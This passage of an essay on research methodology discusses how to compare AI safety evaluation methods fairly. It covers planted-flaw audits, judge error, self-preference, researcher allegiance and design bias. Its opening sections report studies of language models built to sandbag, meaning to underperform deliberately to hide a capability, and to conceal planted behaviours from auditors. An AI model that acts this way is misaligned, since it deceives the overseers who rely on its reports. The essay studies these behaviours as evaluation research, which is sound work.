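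*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) included harmless models for this reason. A red team of three or four people prepared five models, some of which sandbagged, meaning that they concealed a capability by deliberately underperforming on certain tests. The others performed normally but had odd habits, such as overusing double negatives, that might look suspicious. A blue team of the same size had to work out which models were sandbagging. It had 160 person-hours in the first phase, when it could read transcripts, question the models and examine their internal activity. In the second phase it had another 80 person-hours and could also train the models.

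In the first phase, the blue team caught one sandbagging model, missed another and wrongly accused all three harmless ones, for a thoroughness of 0.50 and a precision of 0.25. In the second phase it found the model it had missed, but it still classified only two of the five correctly. The results would have looked much better without the harmless models. Taylor and colleagues say that one blue team and five models are too few to estimate how often these detection methods work in general.

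Sheshadri and colleagues used software as the investigator so they could repeat the test many times. They trained 56 versions of an open model from Meta, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They also trained the models not to admit to these behaviours. An agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic, investigated each model 16 times with each of 13 sets of tools. With ordinary chat alone, it identified the hidden behaviour in 35.5% of runs. The best tool, which used a second model to prepare varied inputs for the target, raised this rate to 58.0%. One tool that altered the target's internal activity lowered it to 22.3%.

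These percentages leave out false alarms. At the end of each run the agent made ten guesses, and the run counted as a success if a model judge decided that any of them described the planted behaviour, so an agent with one right guess and nine wrong ones scored the same as one whose ten guesses were all right. Sheshadri and colleagues also say they did not remove existing quirks from the original model, so some "wrong" guesses may have described real problems that nobody had planted.

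### Whether planted flaws resemble natural ones

Planted flaws make a good reference standard only if methods that find them also find flaws that arise by accident. Andre reports that many usability researchers doubted this, because the results depend on the skill of the person planting the flaws and invented problems are seldom as varied or surprising as real ones.

Planted flaws could be either easier or harder to find than flaws that arise without being planted. Sheshadri and colleagues say that training a model on one narrow behaviour changes a small part of its internal workings, which may make the behaviour easier to detect than one that developed gradually during ordinary training. Taylor and colleagues think their models may be harder to catch than models that sandbag by accident, because a red team designed them to escape detection. They also think retraining may restore their models'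 hidden abilities more easily than in a model that sandbags for reasons of its own.

Planted flaws may favour some methods over others, so even the ranking of methods may be wrong. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri and colleagues planted each behaviour by training models either on documents that described it or on conversations that demonstrated it. They also trained the models not to confess, using a weaker or a stronger form of training. On models trained on documents, the best tool succeeded in more than 80% of runs. This tool has the target continue a piece of plain text, and Sheshadri and colleagues observe that this fits the way these models learned their behaviours. On models trained on conversations and given the stronger training against confession, no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points, and nine of the 12 did worse. A study that planted flaws only with documents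 would have shown a large advantage for the best tool that mostly disappears on other models.

Nobody knows which way of planting flaws produces the ones most like those of future systems. Until someone does, a ranking of evaluation methods that holds across several ways of planting flaws is much more useful than one that depends on a single way.

### How a judge's errors create a difference

Planted flaws are useful for counting distinct failures, but studies that report success rates usually rely on a judge to label thousands of responses. The effect of the judge's errors is easy to calculate. Let α be the share of responses that really are failures. The judge's true positive rate (TPR) is the share of real failures that it labels as failures, and its false positive rate (FPR) is the share of acceptable responses that it wrongly labels as failures. The judge then correctly flags a share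 TPR·α of all responses and wrongly flags a share FPR·(1 − α), so

expected reported rate = TPR·α + FPR·(1 − α).

*Comparison requires valid measurement* gives an example with two systems that both fail half the time, so 1,000 responses from each would include 500 failures. For the first system, the judge has a TPR of 0.76 and an FPR of 0.16, so it flags 380 failures and 80 acceptable responses and reports a failure rate of 0.46. For the second, it has a TPR of 0.90 and an FPR of 0.30, so it flags 450 failures and 150 acceptable responses and reports a rate of 0.60. The judge is right about 800 of the 1,000 responses in both cases, so its overall accuracy doesn't show that the gap of 0.14 comes entirely from its errors.

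The same thing can happen when comparing two methods on one target. Some automated attacks make the target produce confused text, which a judge may mistake for harmful text more often than it would a clear refusal.

If the judge's error rates are the same for both methods, the reported gap is the true gap multiplied by (TPR − FPR). The judge therefore makes the difference look smaller but cannot reverse it, as long as its TPR is higher than its FPR. *SARSteer* (2025), a paper on making audio-language models refuse harmful requests, had people label 500 outputs that a model had also judged. The model wrongly flagged 43 of the 314 outputs that people considered safe and missed three of the 186 they considered unsafe. The paper concludes that its safety improvement was, if anything, larger than reported. That would follow if the judge's error rates were the same with and without the new safeguard,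 but the combined figures for all 500 outputs cannot show whether they were.

False positives matter most when real failures are rare. If only 1% of responses are failures, a judge that flags 76% of failures and 16% of acceptable responses will report a failure rate of about 17%, and about 19 of every 20 responses it flags will be acceptable. False positives accumulate over repeated attempts, just as real failures do, so a method that makes hundreds of attempts at each request can get a high success rate even against a target that never fails.

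*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared the verdicts of four widely used safety judges with human labels for more than 6,400 responses from four open models under several automated attack methods. On data balanced so that half the responses were harmful, the judges did only slightly better than chance on average. Their accuracy varied with both the attack method and the target model. One judge correctly labeled 45% of one model's responses to unmodified requests and 58% of another's. In one comparison, the attack method with the highest reported success rate, which samples up to 10,000 responses per request, fell to last place after the researchers corrected for false positives.

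The coin-flip figure probably makes the judges look worse than they are in ordinary use. The researchers labelled only responses that another automated judge had flagged as harmful, which removed most of the plain refusals, the easiest cases. As a result, they also measured false alarms much better than misses, so their correction covers only false alarms. The change in ranking is still important because it shows that the errors did not affect all methods equally.

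Researchers can correct for both kinds of error if people label a random sample of each method's responses, including some that the judge passed. They can then estimate the TPR and FPR for each method and rearrange the formula:

α = (reported rate − FPR) ÷ (TPR − FPR).

In the example with two systems, this gives 0.50 for both. The correction becomes unreliable when TPR and FPR are close together, as they are for a judge close to chance, because small errors in the estimates then change the answer a lot. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) tests whether a model's rate of unsafe responses is above a chosen limit. It similarly combines a random sample that has both true labels and the judge's labels with further responses that have only the judge's labels.

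### Hiding where a finding came from

Blinding means preventing the judge from knowing which method produced a finding. A physician who expects software to find trivial problems may dismiss a borderline finding from software but accept the same one from a colleague. Findings can reveal their source even after names are removed. Software may write long, tidy messages, while a human tester makes typing errors and changes the subject. An expert's report may cite clinical guidelines. A 40-turn conversation probably did not come from a person who had only ten minutes.

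The labellers in *A Coin Flip for Safety* saw the original request and the target's response, but not the altered request the attack method sent. Hiding the altered request removes the most obvious clue to which method was used, though the response may still look strange in a way typical of one method. Hiding it works less well for long conversations, where a labeller may need to see the earlier messages to understand why the last answer was dangerous.

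For written findings, researchers can put every report into the same format, with the request, the response and the reason the response is harmful, and mix reports from all the methods in random order. If people or software rewrite the reports to make them look alike, somebody should check that the meaning has not changed. Researchers can also ask judges to guess which method produced each finding. If the judges are right much more often than chance, the blinding has failed and the researchers should report that.

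### Model judges and their own kind of output

Blinding is especially difficult with model judges, because they may favour text like their own without knowing who wrote it. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, had eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Qwen answer 620 questions from practising US physicians. Each model then ranked all eight answers to every question, with the names hidden and the order shuffled. All eight favoured their own answers, ranking them an average of 1.22 places higher than the other judges did. The preference weakened slightly when the researchers revealed the names. This measure compares each judge with other models, not with physicians, so it does not show which judge was right about any particular answer.

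In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) tested model judges on tasks where a program could check the truth, such as whether a piece of code passed a test. Some judges were over 50% more likely to pass a failed output if it was their own. The most extreme case was GPT-5 on a coding benchmark, which was about 20 times as likely to do so, but it was also 97% accurate overall, so the ratio compares rare errors. On HealthBench, where the criteria are more subjective, self-preference changed scores by up to 10 points. Criteria about emergency referrals were among the most vulnerable, which matters if a model is judging whether a chatbot sends people with chest pain to hospital. But several judges were harder on their own HealthBench answers than on those of unrelated models.

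Some of what looks like self-preference may be uncertainty. A model that cannot answer a question is also likely to judge answers to it badly, and may choose its own wrong answer more or less at random. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues tested this in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) by replacing the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question. The judges often chose that one too. Uncertainty accounted for 89.6% of the measured self-preference on average, and 44% of the experiments showed no bias or a bias against the judge's own answers. Roytburg and colleagues mostly tested older models than Ansari and colleagues did, and they compared answers in pairs instead of ranking eight at once, so the two results do not directly contradict each other. Together they suggest that the bias exists but that its size depends heavily on the judge and how researchers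 measure it.

The greatest risk for a comparison of evaluation methods is probably in judging written findings. If experts write one set of reports and a model writes the other, a model judge may score the model's reports higher because of their style. *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (2025) describes evidence that models favour their own text over human writing, and that models better at recognising their own text favour it more. Length can also affect scores. Ansari and colleagues cite an experiment by Alvarez-Arenas and colleagues in which model judges gave long medical answers high scores even when they were answers to different questions.

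Choosing a judge from a different developer helps but may not be enough. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) cites evidence that judges also favour models that merely behave like them. Pombal and colleagues found that a majority vote among five judges from different families reduced self-preference without removing it. Agreement among judges can also be misleading. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, the four safety judges were nearly unanimous on some kinds of request where the human labellers consistently disagreed with them.

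## When researchers favour one of the methods

Hiding the source of each finding keeps the judge's preferences out of a comparison study, but not those of the researchers, who choose the targets, set up each arm and know throughout which method is which. Psychotherapy researchers have studied this problem for decades, because the people who run a trial of a therapy have often invented or taught it.

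### Belief, money and fraud

In *Allegiance and Treatment Quality as Moderators of the Comparative Effectiveness of Psychotherapy?*, Schünemann, Jansen and colleagues (2025) use a definition of researcher allegiance that centres on "a belief in the superiority of a treatment", usually together with a belief in the theory behind it. Researchers may also have a stake, often professional, in a method's success. Someone who has spent ten years developing a therapy will be disappointed to publish a trial in which it did worse than another treatment.

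Financial interest in a method is separate from belief in it, though the same person may have both. *Improving the methodological quality of randomized clinical trials assessing psychotherapy* gives examples from therapy research, such as income from training courses, books and speaking. A consultant may earn a good deal from a method they privately doubt, and a graduate student with no such income may still believe in the method completely.

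Schünemann and colleagues describe allegiance as a human tendency to believe in one's own ideas, with some loss of objectivity, and advise against reading it as a deliberate attempt to skew results. A researcher who puts the rival method at a disadvantage may sincerely think the trial was fair, so neither an audit of the data nor a declaration of income would reveal the problem.

Researchers rarely mention their allegiances. Dragioti, Dimoliatis and Evangelou (2015), in *Disclosure of researcher allegiance in meta-analyses and randomised controlled trials of psychotherapy*, examined 1,198 randomised trials and classed 793, about two-thirds, as allegiant. The researchers reported their allegiance in 25 of the 793 and controlled for it in one. That proportion of allegiant trials may be too high for the field as a whole, because Dragioti and colleagues took their trials from reviews that included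 at least one allegiant trial, and they counted a paper as allegiant even if it only explained one therapy more fully than the other. Of the 146 reviews, 107 had a statement about other conflicts of interest, but only 25 discussed allegiance.

### How to measure a preference

Researchers usually measure allegiance by reading a trial's published report for signs of it. Dragioti and colleagues used a six-point scale. A trial scores 5 if one of its authors developed the therapy and also trained or supervised the therapists, and 4 if an author developed the therapy but did not train or supervise them. Scores of 3 and 2 are for trials whose authors advocate a therapy they did not develop. A trial scores 1 if its report explains one therapy more fully, and 0 if the report shows no visible preference. The scorers do not look at the trial's results.

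*The Researcher's Own Therapy Allegiances* (Luborsky, Diguer and colleagues, 1999) added two other measures of allegiance: ratings by colleagues who knew each researcher well, and the researchers' ratings of themselves. The two sets agreed only moderately, so at least one of them is a rough measure.

All three measures are usually taken after the trial, so the result may have produced some of the allegiance they measure. A researcher whose therapy has just won may write about it more warmly, and colleagues may remember that it won. Having invented the therapy is a better indicator in this respect, because the result can't change it.

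### What therapy trials show

Luborsky and colleagues reviewed 29 studies that compared treatments. Three measures of the researchers' allegiance each correlated with the results, and together they explained 69% of the variance in which treatment did better and by how much.

Later estimates are lower. *Researcher allegiance in psychotherapy outcome research* (Munder, Brütsch and colleagues, 2013) combined 30 meta-analyses (studies that pool the results of earlier ones) and found an average correlation of 0.262 between allegiance and outcome, which corresponds to about 7% of the variance in outcomes. The correlation was consistent across types of patient and treatment, but it varied with whether the reviewers favoured the hypothesis that allegiance causes bias, so research on allegiance may be biased by allegiance too.

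Munder, Gerger and colleagues (2011), in *Testing the allegiance bias hypothesis*, studied why researchers' allegiance to a therapy correlates with trial results, using 79 comparisons of therapies for depression or post-traumatic stress disorder. The correlation was stronger in trials of low quality. The data also fitted the explanation that allegiance leads to differences in the "conceptual quality" of the treatments, which in turn affect the results. Roughly, this means that researchers tended to compare a fully worked-out version of the therapy they preferred with a thin version of the other one.

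Dragioti, Dimoliatis and colleagues (2015), in *A systematic appraisal of allegiance effect in randomized controlled trials of psychotherapy*, measured the effect in 240 trials, most of which compared a therapy with a control such as a waiting list or usual care. The odds ratio in favour of the therapy was 1.31 times as large in allegiant trials as in others (95% confidence interval 1.03 to 1.66). If the other trials gave a therapy an odds ratio of 2, allegiant trials would typically give it about 2.6. The 1.31 figure is an average over 30 meta-analyses, and in 12 of them the odds ratio was smaller in allegiant trials.

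The details of that study are more useful to AI evaluators than its average result. When a researcher had developed the therapy and also supervised or trained the therapists, the ratio rose to 2.39, although this figure rests on only six meta-analyses. The ratio was 0.99, showing no sign of inflation, where researchers had checked that the therapists delivered the treatment as intended, and 1.54 where they had not. The confidence intervals for those two figures overlap, but in a further analysis, checking delivery was the only factor that helped to explain why the meta-analyses differed.

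### Perhaps researchers favour what works

Researchers may prefer a therapy because it is better, which would explain all of these correlations without any bias. The preferred therapy would then win even in a perfectly fair trial, and correcting for allegiance would remove a true difference.

In *Is the allegiance effect an epiphenomenon of true efficacy differences between treatments?*, Munder, Flückiger and colleagues (2012) tested whether researchers' allegiance to a treatment predicts trial results only because researchers favour treatments that work better. They looked only at comparisons between treatments that appear to work equally well, in this case different versions of trauma-focused therapy for post-traumatic stress disorder. If researchers only favour what works, allegiance should not predict the results of these comparisons, because there is no true difference to favour. Across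 29 comparisons from 20 studies, allegiance still explained 12% of the variance in results.

This is good evidence that the innocent explanation is incomplete, but it has gaps. Some versions of the therapy may be slightly better than others. Munder and colleagues also measured allegiance from the published reports, so researchers whose therapy won by luck may have written as if they had favoured it all along. And a team may deliver its own version more skilfully because it has had more practice, which would bias the comparison even if nobody's beliefs had affected their judgement.

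Zimmerman and Marcus (2024), in *Does Researcher Allegiance Bias Outcomes in Psychotherapy Research?*, found 19 pairs of studies that compared the same two therapies for the same disorder but were run by researchers with opposite allegiances. They counted a pair as suggesting bias if one team declared its own therapy superior and the other team either declared its own superior or called the two equal. Ten of the 19 pairs met this criterion. Zimmerman (2021) reported in *Allegiance Association or Bias?*, an earlier account of the work, that the ten included five of the seven most closely matched pairs, and that the results of a minority of all the pairs looked more like true differences between the therapies.

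The criterion makes it fairly easy for a pair of trials to count as evidence of bias. If one therapy really is a little better and both trials are small, one team may detect the difference while the other misses it, and the pair could count even if neither team was biased. So bias could have affected the ten of 19 pairs that met the criterion, but it didn't necessarily affect all of them.

### How 69% and 12% can both be reported

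The two figures measure different things. Luborsky and colleagues combined three measures of allegiance, while Munder and colleagues used one. The 69% also includes any correlation that arises because researchers favour better treatments, which the 2012 study was designed to exclude. Using more measures also increases the variance explained by chance. In an ordinary regression on 29 studies, three meaningless measures would explain about 11% of the variance on average, and one would explain about 4%.

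The share of variance that a factor explains also depends on how much else varies. Schünemann and colleagues re-examined trials of humanistic therapy, a family of approaches that emphasises empathy and self-understanding. Humanistic therapy did worse than its rivals on average, but in trials without a clear allegiance against it, its disadvantage was smaller by 0.18 standard deviations at the end of treatment and by 0.21 at follow-up. Although these two figures are nearly the same, allegiance explained about 7% of the variance between trials at the end of treatment and about 71% at follow-up, presumably because the trials with follow-up data differed less in other ways.

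The 69% therefore does not mean that researchers' preferences produced two-thirds of any effect. The size of the shift in results is a better guide than the percentage of variance to how much allegiance could change a comparison.

### Where the effect failed to appear

Schünemann and colleagues expected allegiance to matter in the humanistic trials, but in general it did not. They analysed 50 studies and found that allegiance made a statistically significant difference to two of five outcomes, one of which rested on only nine studies. The effect on the main outcome, symptoms at the end of treatment, was in the same direction but not significant. The researchers suggest that the trials were too well run for allegiance to have much effect, which would fit the 2011 finding. Only 10% of the studies showed allegiance in favour of humanistic therapy, so there were also few such studies to compare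 with the rest. All four researchers disclose that they trained in cognitive behavioural therapy, the main rival of humanistic therapy.

*Allegiance effects in cognitive processing therapy (CPT)* (2024) also found no association in 17 trials of a treatment for post-traumatic stress disorder. But the allegiances in those trials were mostly small or negligible, so the result is weak evidence about strong ones.

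*Allegiance Bias and Therapist Effects* (Wilson, Wilfley and colleagues, 2011) describes a more persuasive trial, in which investigators with different allegiances tested the same three treatments for binge eating at several sites. If allegiance had affected the results, each treatment should have done best where its supporters worked. Wilson and colleagues found no such pattern, and at two years two of the treatments had done clearly better than the third. They credit good control and proper training of the therapists.

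In *Allegiance effects in mindfulness-based interventions for psychiatric disorders*, Goldberg and Tucker reanalysed 60 comparisons between mindfulness and other psychological treatments. Mindfulness had a small advantage overall, but they found no evidence of an advantage in the comparisons where the researchers had no allegiance or balanced allegiances.

Good study design seems able to greatly reduce the risk of bias from researchers' allegiance to a method, so readers probably can't correct for that bias by subtracting a fixed amount from every result.

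### Experts who were told who had hired them

None of the therapy studies assigned allegiances at random, so they all leave some doubt about cause. An experiment on forensic experts removes most of that doubt. Murrie, Boccaccini and colleagues (2013, *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?*) paid 108 psychologists and psychiatrists to assess the risk posed by sexual offenders. They led some to believe that they were working for the prosecution and others for the defence. They chose the sides at random and gave every expert the same four case files (Murrie and Boccaccini, 2014, *(Un)Reliability in Forensic Mental Health Evaluations*).

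The Association for Psychological Science's *Forensic Experts May Be Biased By the Side That Retains Them* describes an elaborate deception in which the experts attended a two-day workshop on the assessment instruments, then came back weeks later and met a real attorney. Those who thought the prosecution was paying gave the offenders higher risk scores than those who thought the defence was paying. The largest difference was 0.85 standard deviations. With a difference that size, if the scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen expert from the prosecution's group would give a higher score than one from the defence's group about 73% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no difference.

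This effect, called adversarial allegiance, did not appear in every expert. Otzipka and Volbert (2026) note in *The analysis of competing hypotheses and expert witness testimony* that it was stronger on a checklist of psychopathic traits, which requires clinical judgement, than on a more standardised instrument. In follow-up surveys, Murrie and Boccaccini found that the experts knew about allegiance in general but often did not think they were vulnerable to it.

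In real court cases, experts can choose which side to work for. Neal (2016), in *Are Forensic Experts Already Biased before Adversarial Legal Parties Hire Them?*, asked 206 forensic psychologists which death penalty cases they would accept. Most would work for anyone, but 18 would refuse only the prosecution, and these 18 opposed the death penalty more strongly on average than those who would work for anyone. Nobody would refuse only the defence. Experts in real cases can therefore be partial because of the views that led them to choose a side or because that side hired them, and a comparison of these experts would not separate the two effects.

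Otzipka and Volbert found a weaker effect among 159 people, many of them students, who assessed a witness statement in a fictional abuse case. The party that had supposedly hired them did not significantly affect how credible they found the statement, but it did affect which evidence they emphasised. Half the participants used a structured procedure for weighing competing explanations, which did not reduce the effect. Earlier attempts to counter allegiance by asking assessors to consider the opposite view had also mostly failed, so telling assessors to be fair is probably not enough.

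### How far this carries over to AI safety

People who compare AI evaluation methods have often built one of them, as Huang and colleagues had when they compared attack methods. On the scale for therapy trials, someone who developed a tool and also operated it or trained its operators would score 5, the level at which the inflation was greatest.

The main route that Munder and colleagues identified also has a close equivalent in AI safety evaluation. A tool's developers know its settings and failure modes, and they usually put more effort into getting it to work than into the method they compare it with. In the Huang comparison, the new method could draw on 392 responses to each request, while the established method had one. There is no evidence that a preference led to this choice, which could just as easily have come from following different conventions for the two methods. But a team that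 favoured the established method would probably have noticed the difference.

Some of the ways researchers' preferences can bias psychotherapy trials are weaker in AI research. An enthusiastic therapist may encourage patients to improve, whereas a chatbot answering a test question has no information about which method the researchers favour. Other researchers can also rerun an automated arm if its code, settings and target are available, which is impossible for a course of therapy with the same patients. Arms that use human red-teamers are closer to therapy, because researchers recruit and brief the red-teamers and decide how much to encourage them.

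The developers of an automated tool can also try it on the target, see where it fails and adjust it many times before the official count begins. Therapy research has no equivalent, because therapists cannot repeatedly treat the same patient from the beginning. If the human testers first meet the target on the day of the study, the tool has a large advantage that may not appear in the results.

Allegiance should affect judging more when the task requires more judgement. There is little room for preference when a program checks whether a model revealed a certain password, and much more when the question is whether a medical answer is dangerous. The forensic experiment suggests that paid judges who know which side hired them will tend to favour that side on borderline answers. A contractor who grades findings for the company that sells the red-teaming software is in a similar position. Allegiance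 can also affect the results of software judges, because people choose the software, write its instructions and set its threshold, sometimes after seeing which version gives sensible-looking results.

No known study has measured an allegiance effect in AI safety evaluation, so there is no basis for marking down a developer's result by 31% or any other figure. The reason for concern is that the conditions are similar to those in psychotherapy research, where results show that the effect can be close to zero when researchers control those conditions well.

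Two of the designs described above could fill the gap. Researchers could look for pairs of studies in which opposed teams compared the same two methods on similar targets, as Zimmerman and Marcus did with therapies. They might not find enough, because software developers have more reason to publish such comparisons than professional red-teamers or physicians do. If nearly all the published studies come from one side, researchers can't compare the two sides' results to estimate an effect. An experiment would be quicker. Researchers could give a few hundred paid judges the same set of findings, tell a random half of the judges that a software company had hired them and the other half that a firm of human red-teamers had, and compare the verdicts.

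Even if researchers clearly favour one method, their result may still be right. Engineers may build automated red-teaming tools because they have seen good evidence that software finds more failures. A developer's favourable result is a reason to check how the competing method was set up, and to wait for a similar result from someone who would have preferred a different one.

### Rival camps in one study

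One way to get such a result is an adversarial collaboration, in which researchers who disagree design a study jointly, record what each side predicts, and usually have a third person act as arbiter. The best-known example is *Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects?* by Mellers, Hertwig and Kahneman (2001), who thought the method was new but later acknowledged in an erratum that Latham, Erez and Locke had used it in 1988.

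The dispute concerned a famous error of reasoning. People read about Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate who cares about social justice, and many judge it more probable that she is a feminist bank teller than that she is a bank teller. That cannot be right, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Kahneman thought people make the error because Linda resembles their idea of a feminist. Hertwig thought some of them were misreading "and", which can cover everyone in either group, as in "friends and colleagues". He predicted that the error would disappear if the question was about numbers of people and used the less ambiguous phrase "and are", while Kahneman predicted that it would remain.

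Mellers, the arbiter, collected the data. Each group of students estimated how many of 100 people like Linda fitted one description. The error appears when the average estimate for the combined description is significantly higher than the average for bank tellers. The experiments differed in how many unrelated categories, such as schoolteachers, the students also judged.

| Description of people like Linda | Experiment 1: one other category | Experiment 2: no other category | Experiment 3: five other categories, ranked first |
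|---|---|---|---|
| Bank tellers | 24.6 | 21.4 | 14.3 |
| Combined, with "and" | 39.9 | 30.4 | 26.4 |
| Combined, with "and are" | 40.2 | 21.8 | 22.8 |

The first experiment, which the two sides planned together, favoured Kahneman. Hertwig then proposed the second, without the extra categories, and the error vanished with the wording "and are". Kahneman proposed the third, with more categories and a ranking task, and the error came back. Each man had a sensible reason for his design, and each got the result he expected. If they had worked separately, they could have published two honest papers with opposite conclusions.

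The collaboration established that the extra categories matter, which nobody had foreseen. Hertwig accepted that the ambiguity of "and" was only one cause of the error, and Kahneman accepted that some conditions override the mental shortcut he had proposed. They disagreed about why the extra categories matter. Kahneman considered the ambiguity explanation conclusively rejected for the first and third experiments, while Hertwig thought it too early to say that ambiguity played no part in them.

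Drawing on their experience, Mellers and colleagues suggest that both sides say in advance which results would change their minds and how they would interpret unwelcome ones, and that the arbiter write this down. Both sides should also accept that the first study will be inconclusive and allow each side one more. The arbiter should control the data and be free to publish with only one side if the other withdraws. These rules would suit, for example, a dispute between the developers of an attacker model and a team of clinical red-teamers. The two sides would have to agree on what counts as one flaw before either had any findings to defend.

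The psychologists Cory Clark and Philip Tetlock have since argued that adversarial collaboration should become standard practice in the behavioural sciences. They make a general case and do not resolve a particular dispute. They also leave unsolved the practical problem that a researcher whose view the literature already clearly favours has little reason to accept an opponent's invitation.

Tetlock also took part in the best-known attempt to apply the method to AI. The Forecasting Research Institute ran it in April and May 2023, after a tournament in which specialists and generalist forecasters had disagreed widely about threats to humanity. According to the institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, the project brought together 22 people in two groups. The concerned group put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe before 2100 at 20%, and the sceptical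 group, mostly forecasters with excellent records, put it at 0.12%. Both groups spent many hours on each other's arguments and looked for events before 2030 that would change their minds.

Neither group moved much towards the other. One of the best questions they found would be expected to narrow the gap of roughly 20 percentage points by only about one. They were closer over the next thousand years, for which the sceptics gave a 30% chance that AI would do severe harm to humanity and the concerned group gave 40%. 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024) also highlighted this agreement. So the project showed that much of the dispute was about timing and that simple misunderstanding was not the main cause, but it did not settle who is right about this century. The journal version, Rosenberg (2025), *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*, is subtitled as an exploration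 of the method's limits.

Evaluation methods are a more promising subject, because the two sides can get an answer within weeks. If an arbiter plants 20 flaws in a chatbot, the number each side finds doesn't depend on anyone's view of the next 75 years. The disagreement would probably shift to whether the planted flaws were realistic, much as Hertwig and Kahneman later argued about the extra categories. That would still be progress, since the two sides could test the flaws' realism next.

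An adversarial collaboration protects only the methods whose supporters take part. Two teams that both build attacker software might agree to measure attack success rate, to use a list of goals that suits software, and to fill the expert-review arm with whichever physicians were available that week. Although the teams are rivals, these choices would favour both their methods over expert review. A fair study would also need a participant who believes in expert review.

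### Would neutral researchers do better?

The usual objection to giving the whole study to researchers with no preference is that they will use every method badly. Someone who has never built an attacker model will leave one on its default settings, and someone who has never run a red team will recruit the wrong people and give them vague instructions. The developers of every method could then say, with some justification, that the study did not test their method.

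A comparison by researchers who are equally unskilled in every method would also be unfair, because some methods need more skill than others. A researcher can run an existing automated evaluation reasonably well by following its instructions, but human red-teaming depends far more on skill in choosing and briefing testers. If beginners run both, the automated evaluation may do nearly as well as it can while human red-teaming falls well short of its potential, and the researchers will attribute the difference to the methods. A neutral comparison study therefore needs authors who favour none of the methods and are about equally competent in all of them.

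The objection shows only that a method's developers should run their own arm of the comparison, not the whole comparison. Schünemann and colleagues describe therapy trials in which supporters of each approach plan and supervise the treatment they believe in. The binge-eating trial had investigators who favoured different treatments and still found clear differences between them. In an AI study, the attacker model's developers could tune it and the clinical red-teamers could recruit their own testers. People with no stake in either method could write the list of goals, hold the reference standard and judge the findings.

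Such a study would show what each method can do when its users are good at it. A hospital with no specialist staff may get much less out of the same tools, so the neutral beginners' results could be more relevant to it.

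## Study designs that settle the result in advance

A study has design bias when its choice of methods, target, test cases and measures makes one result likely regardless of the truth. This can happen even if every method has a skilled and willing team behind it.

*Equipoise, design bias, and randomized controlled trials* (Fries and Krishnan, 2004) describes this problem in medicine. It reviewed the abstracts of 45 company-funded drug trials accepted for a 2001 rheumatology conference, and the sponsor's drug won in all of them. Doctors are supposed to run a randomised trial only when there is real uncertainty about which treatment is better, a state called equipoise, so over many trials the sponsor's drug should win about half the time.

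Fries and Krishnan thought the main cause was the way companies plan trials. By the time a company pays for a large trial, it has done laboratory work and smaller trials and has dropped most of its candidate drugs. Its staff and consultants then choose the patients, doses, duration, outcomes and comparison drug that are likely to give a good result. Fries had often taken part in this process, which he and Krishnan called "designing for success".

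Some of the 45 results were easy to foresee. In 32 of the trials one group took a placebo, and earlier research had probably suggested that the drug would beat it. Trials between rival drugs are more revealing, because the sponsors can't all be right. Heres, Davis and colleagues reviewed such trials for a class of schizophrenia drugs in *Why Olanzapine Beats Risperidone, Risperidone Beats Quetiapine, and Quetiapine Beats Olanzapine* (2006). The reported result favoured the sponsor's drug in 90% of the company-funded studies, and studies of the same two drugs reached opposite conclusions when different companies paid for them. The reviewers found possible sources of bias in the doses, the rules for admitting patients, the statistics and the wording of the results.

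The trials were still useful when pooled. *A Meta-Analysis of Head-to-Head Comparisons of Second-Generation Antipsychotics* later combined 78 studies with 13,558 participants. Olanzapine did better than risperidone, and both did better than quetiapine, so the false claim in the circle was that quetiapine beats olanzapine. Accounting for sponsorship did not change the results much. But pooling works best when each drug has a company to pay for favourable trials. Human red-teaming and expert review have fewer backers of this kind than automated tools, so pooling the published comparisons of AI evaluation methods might reproduce the bias.

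### What randomisation and blinding leave open

A randomised trial assigns patients to drugs by chance, so the groups should be alike at the start. Randomisation and blinding both protect a comparison, but neither changes the terms someone has already set for it.

Suppose a company tests its drug against half the usual dose of a rival. If it assigns patients at random, makes the pills look identical and analyses the data perfectly, the trial will give a sound estimate of how its drug compares with half the usual dose of the rival. A reader would be wrong to take this as a comparison of the two drugs.

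A comparison of AI evaluation methods can go wrong in the same way. Researchers could assign 200 goals at random to attacker software or to clinicians, and hide the source of every transcript from the judges. The software would still have an advantage if its developers had written all 200 goals in the form it handles best, because randomisation would only spread those goals evenly between the two arms.

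### Whether a foreseeable result is a bad one

Fries and Krishnan argued that design bias is "not necessarily" a bad thing. Running large trials only for drugs that have shown promise saves money and exposes fewer patients to drugs that are useless or toxic. The same reasoning applies to AI evaluation, though less strongly, because no patients are at risk. If a team's attacker model failed in every pilot, a full comparison with expert red-teamers would waste the red-teamers' time.

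A developer might be sure of winning because the method is better or because the test is easy to win, and this defence covers only the first reason. Pilot studies make a developer confident in both cases, and the published result looks the same. Having somebody else choose the rival method, the test cases and the target would distinguish the two, because a method that is really better should usually still win.

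Felson and Glantz (2004) replied to Fries and Krishnan in *A surplus of positive trials*, pointing out that good drugs sometimes fail in trials by chance. A trial with 80% power has an 80% chance of detecting a real benefit. Even if all 45 drugs worked, the chance that 45 independent trials with this power would all succeed is 0.8 to the power of 45, or about 4 in 100,000. With 99% power it would be about 64%. So either the companies had designed trials that were unusually likely to succeed, or some failures were never presented at the conference or were presented as successes.

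Felson and Glantz suspected publication bias, which arises after a study has finished, when researchers publish favourable results more often than unfavourable ones. Fries and Krishnan had played this down, citing cancer research in which 81% of positive trials and 70% of negative ones were published. If half of all trials were positive, those rates would make about 54% of published trials positive, far short of 45 out of 45. Felson and Glantz cited worse cases. Trials of glucosamine for arthritis, nearly all industry-funded, had looked positive until a large publicly funded trial found no benefit.

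Both kinds of bias probably contributed. The 45 out of 45 result is extreme, since it comes from abstracts at one meeting in one specialty. In a review of 370 trials in many fields, which Felson and Glantz cite, the experimental drug was the treatment of choice in 51% of trials with commercial funding and 16% of those with non-profit funding.

### The choices that tilt a comparison

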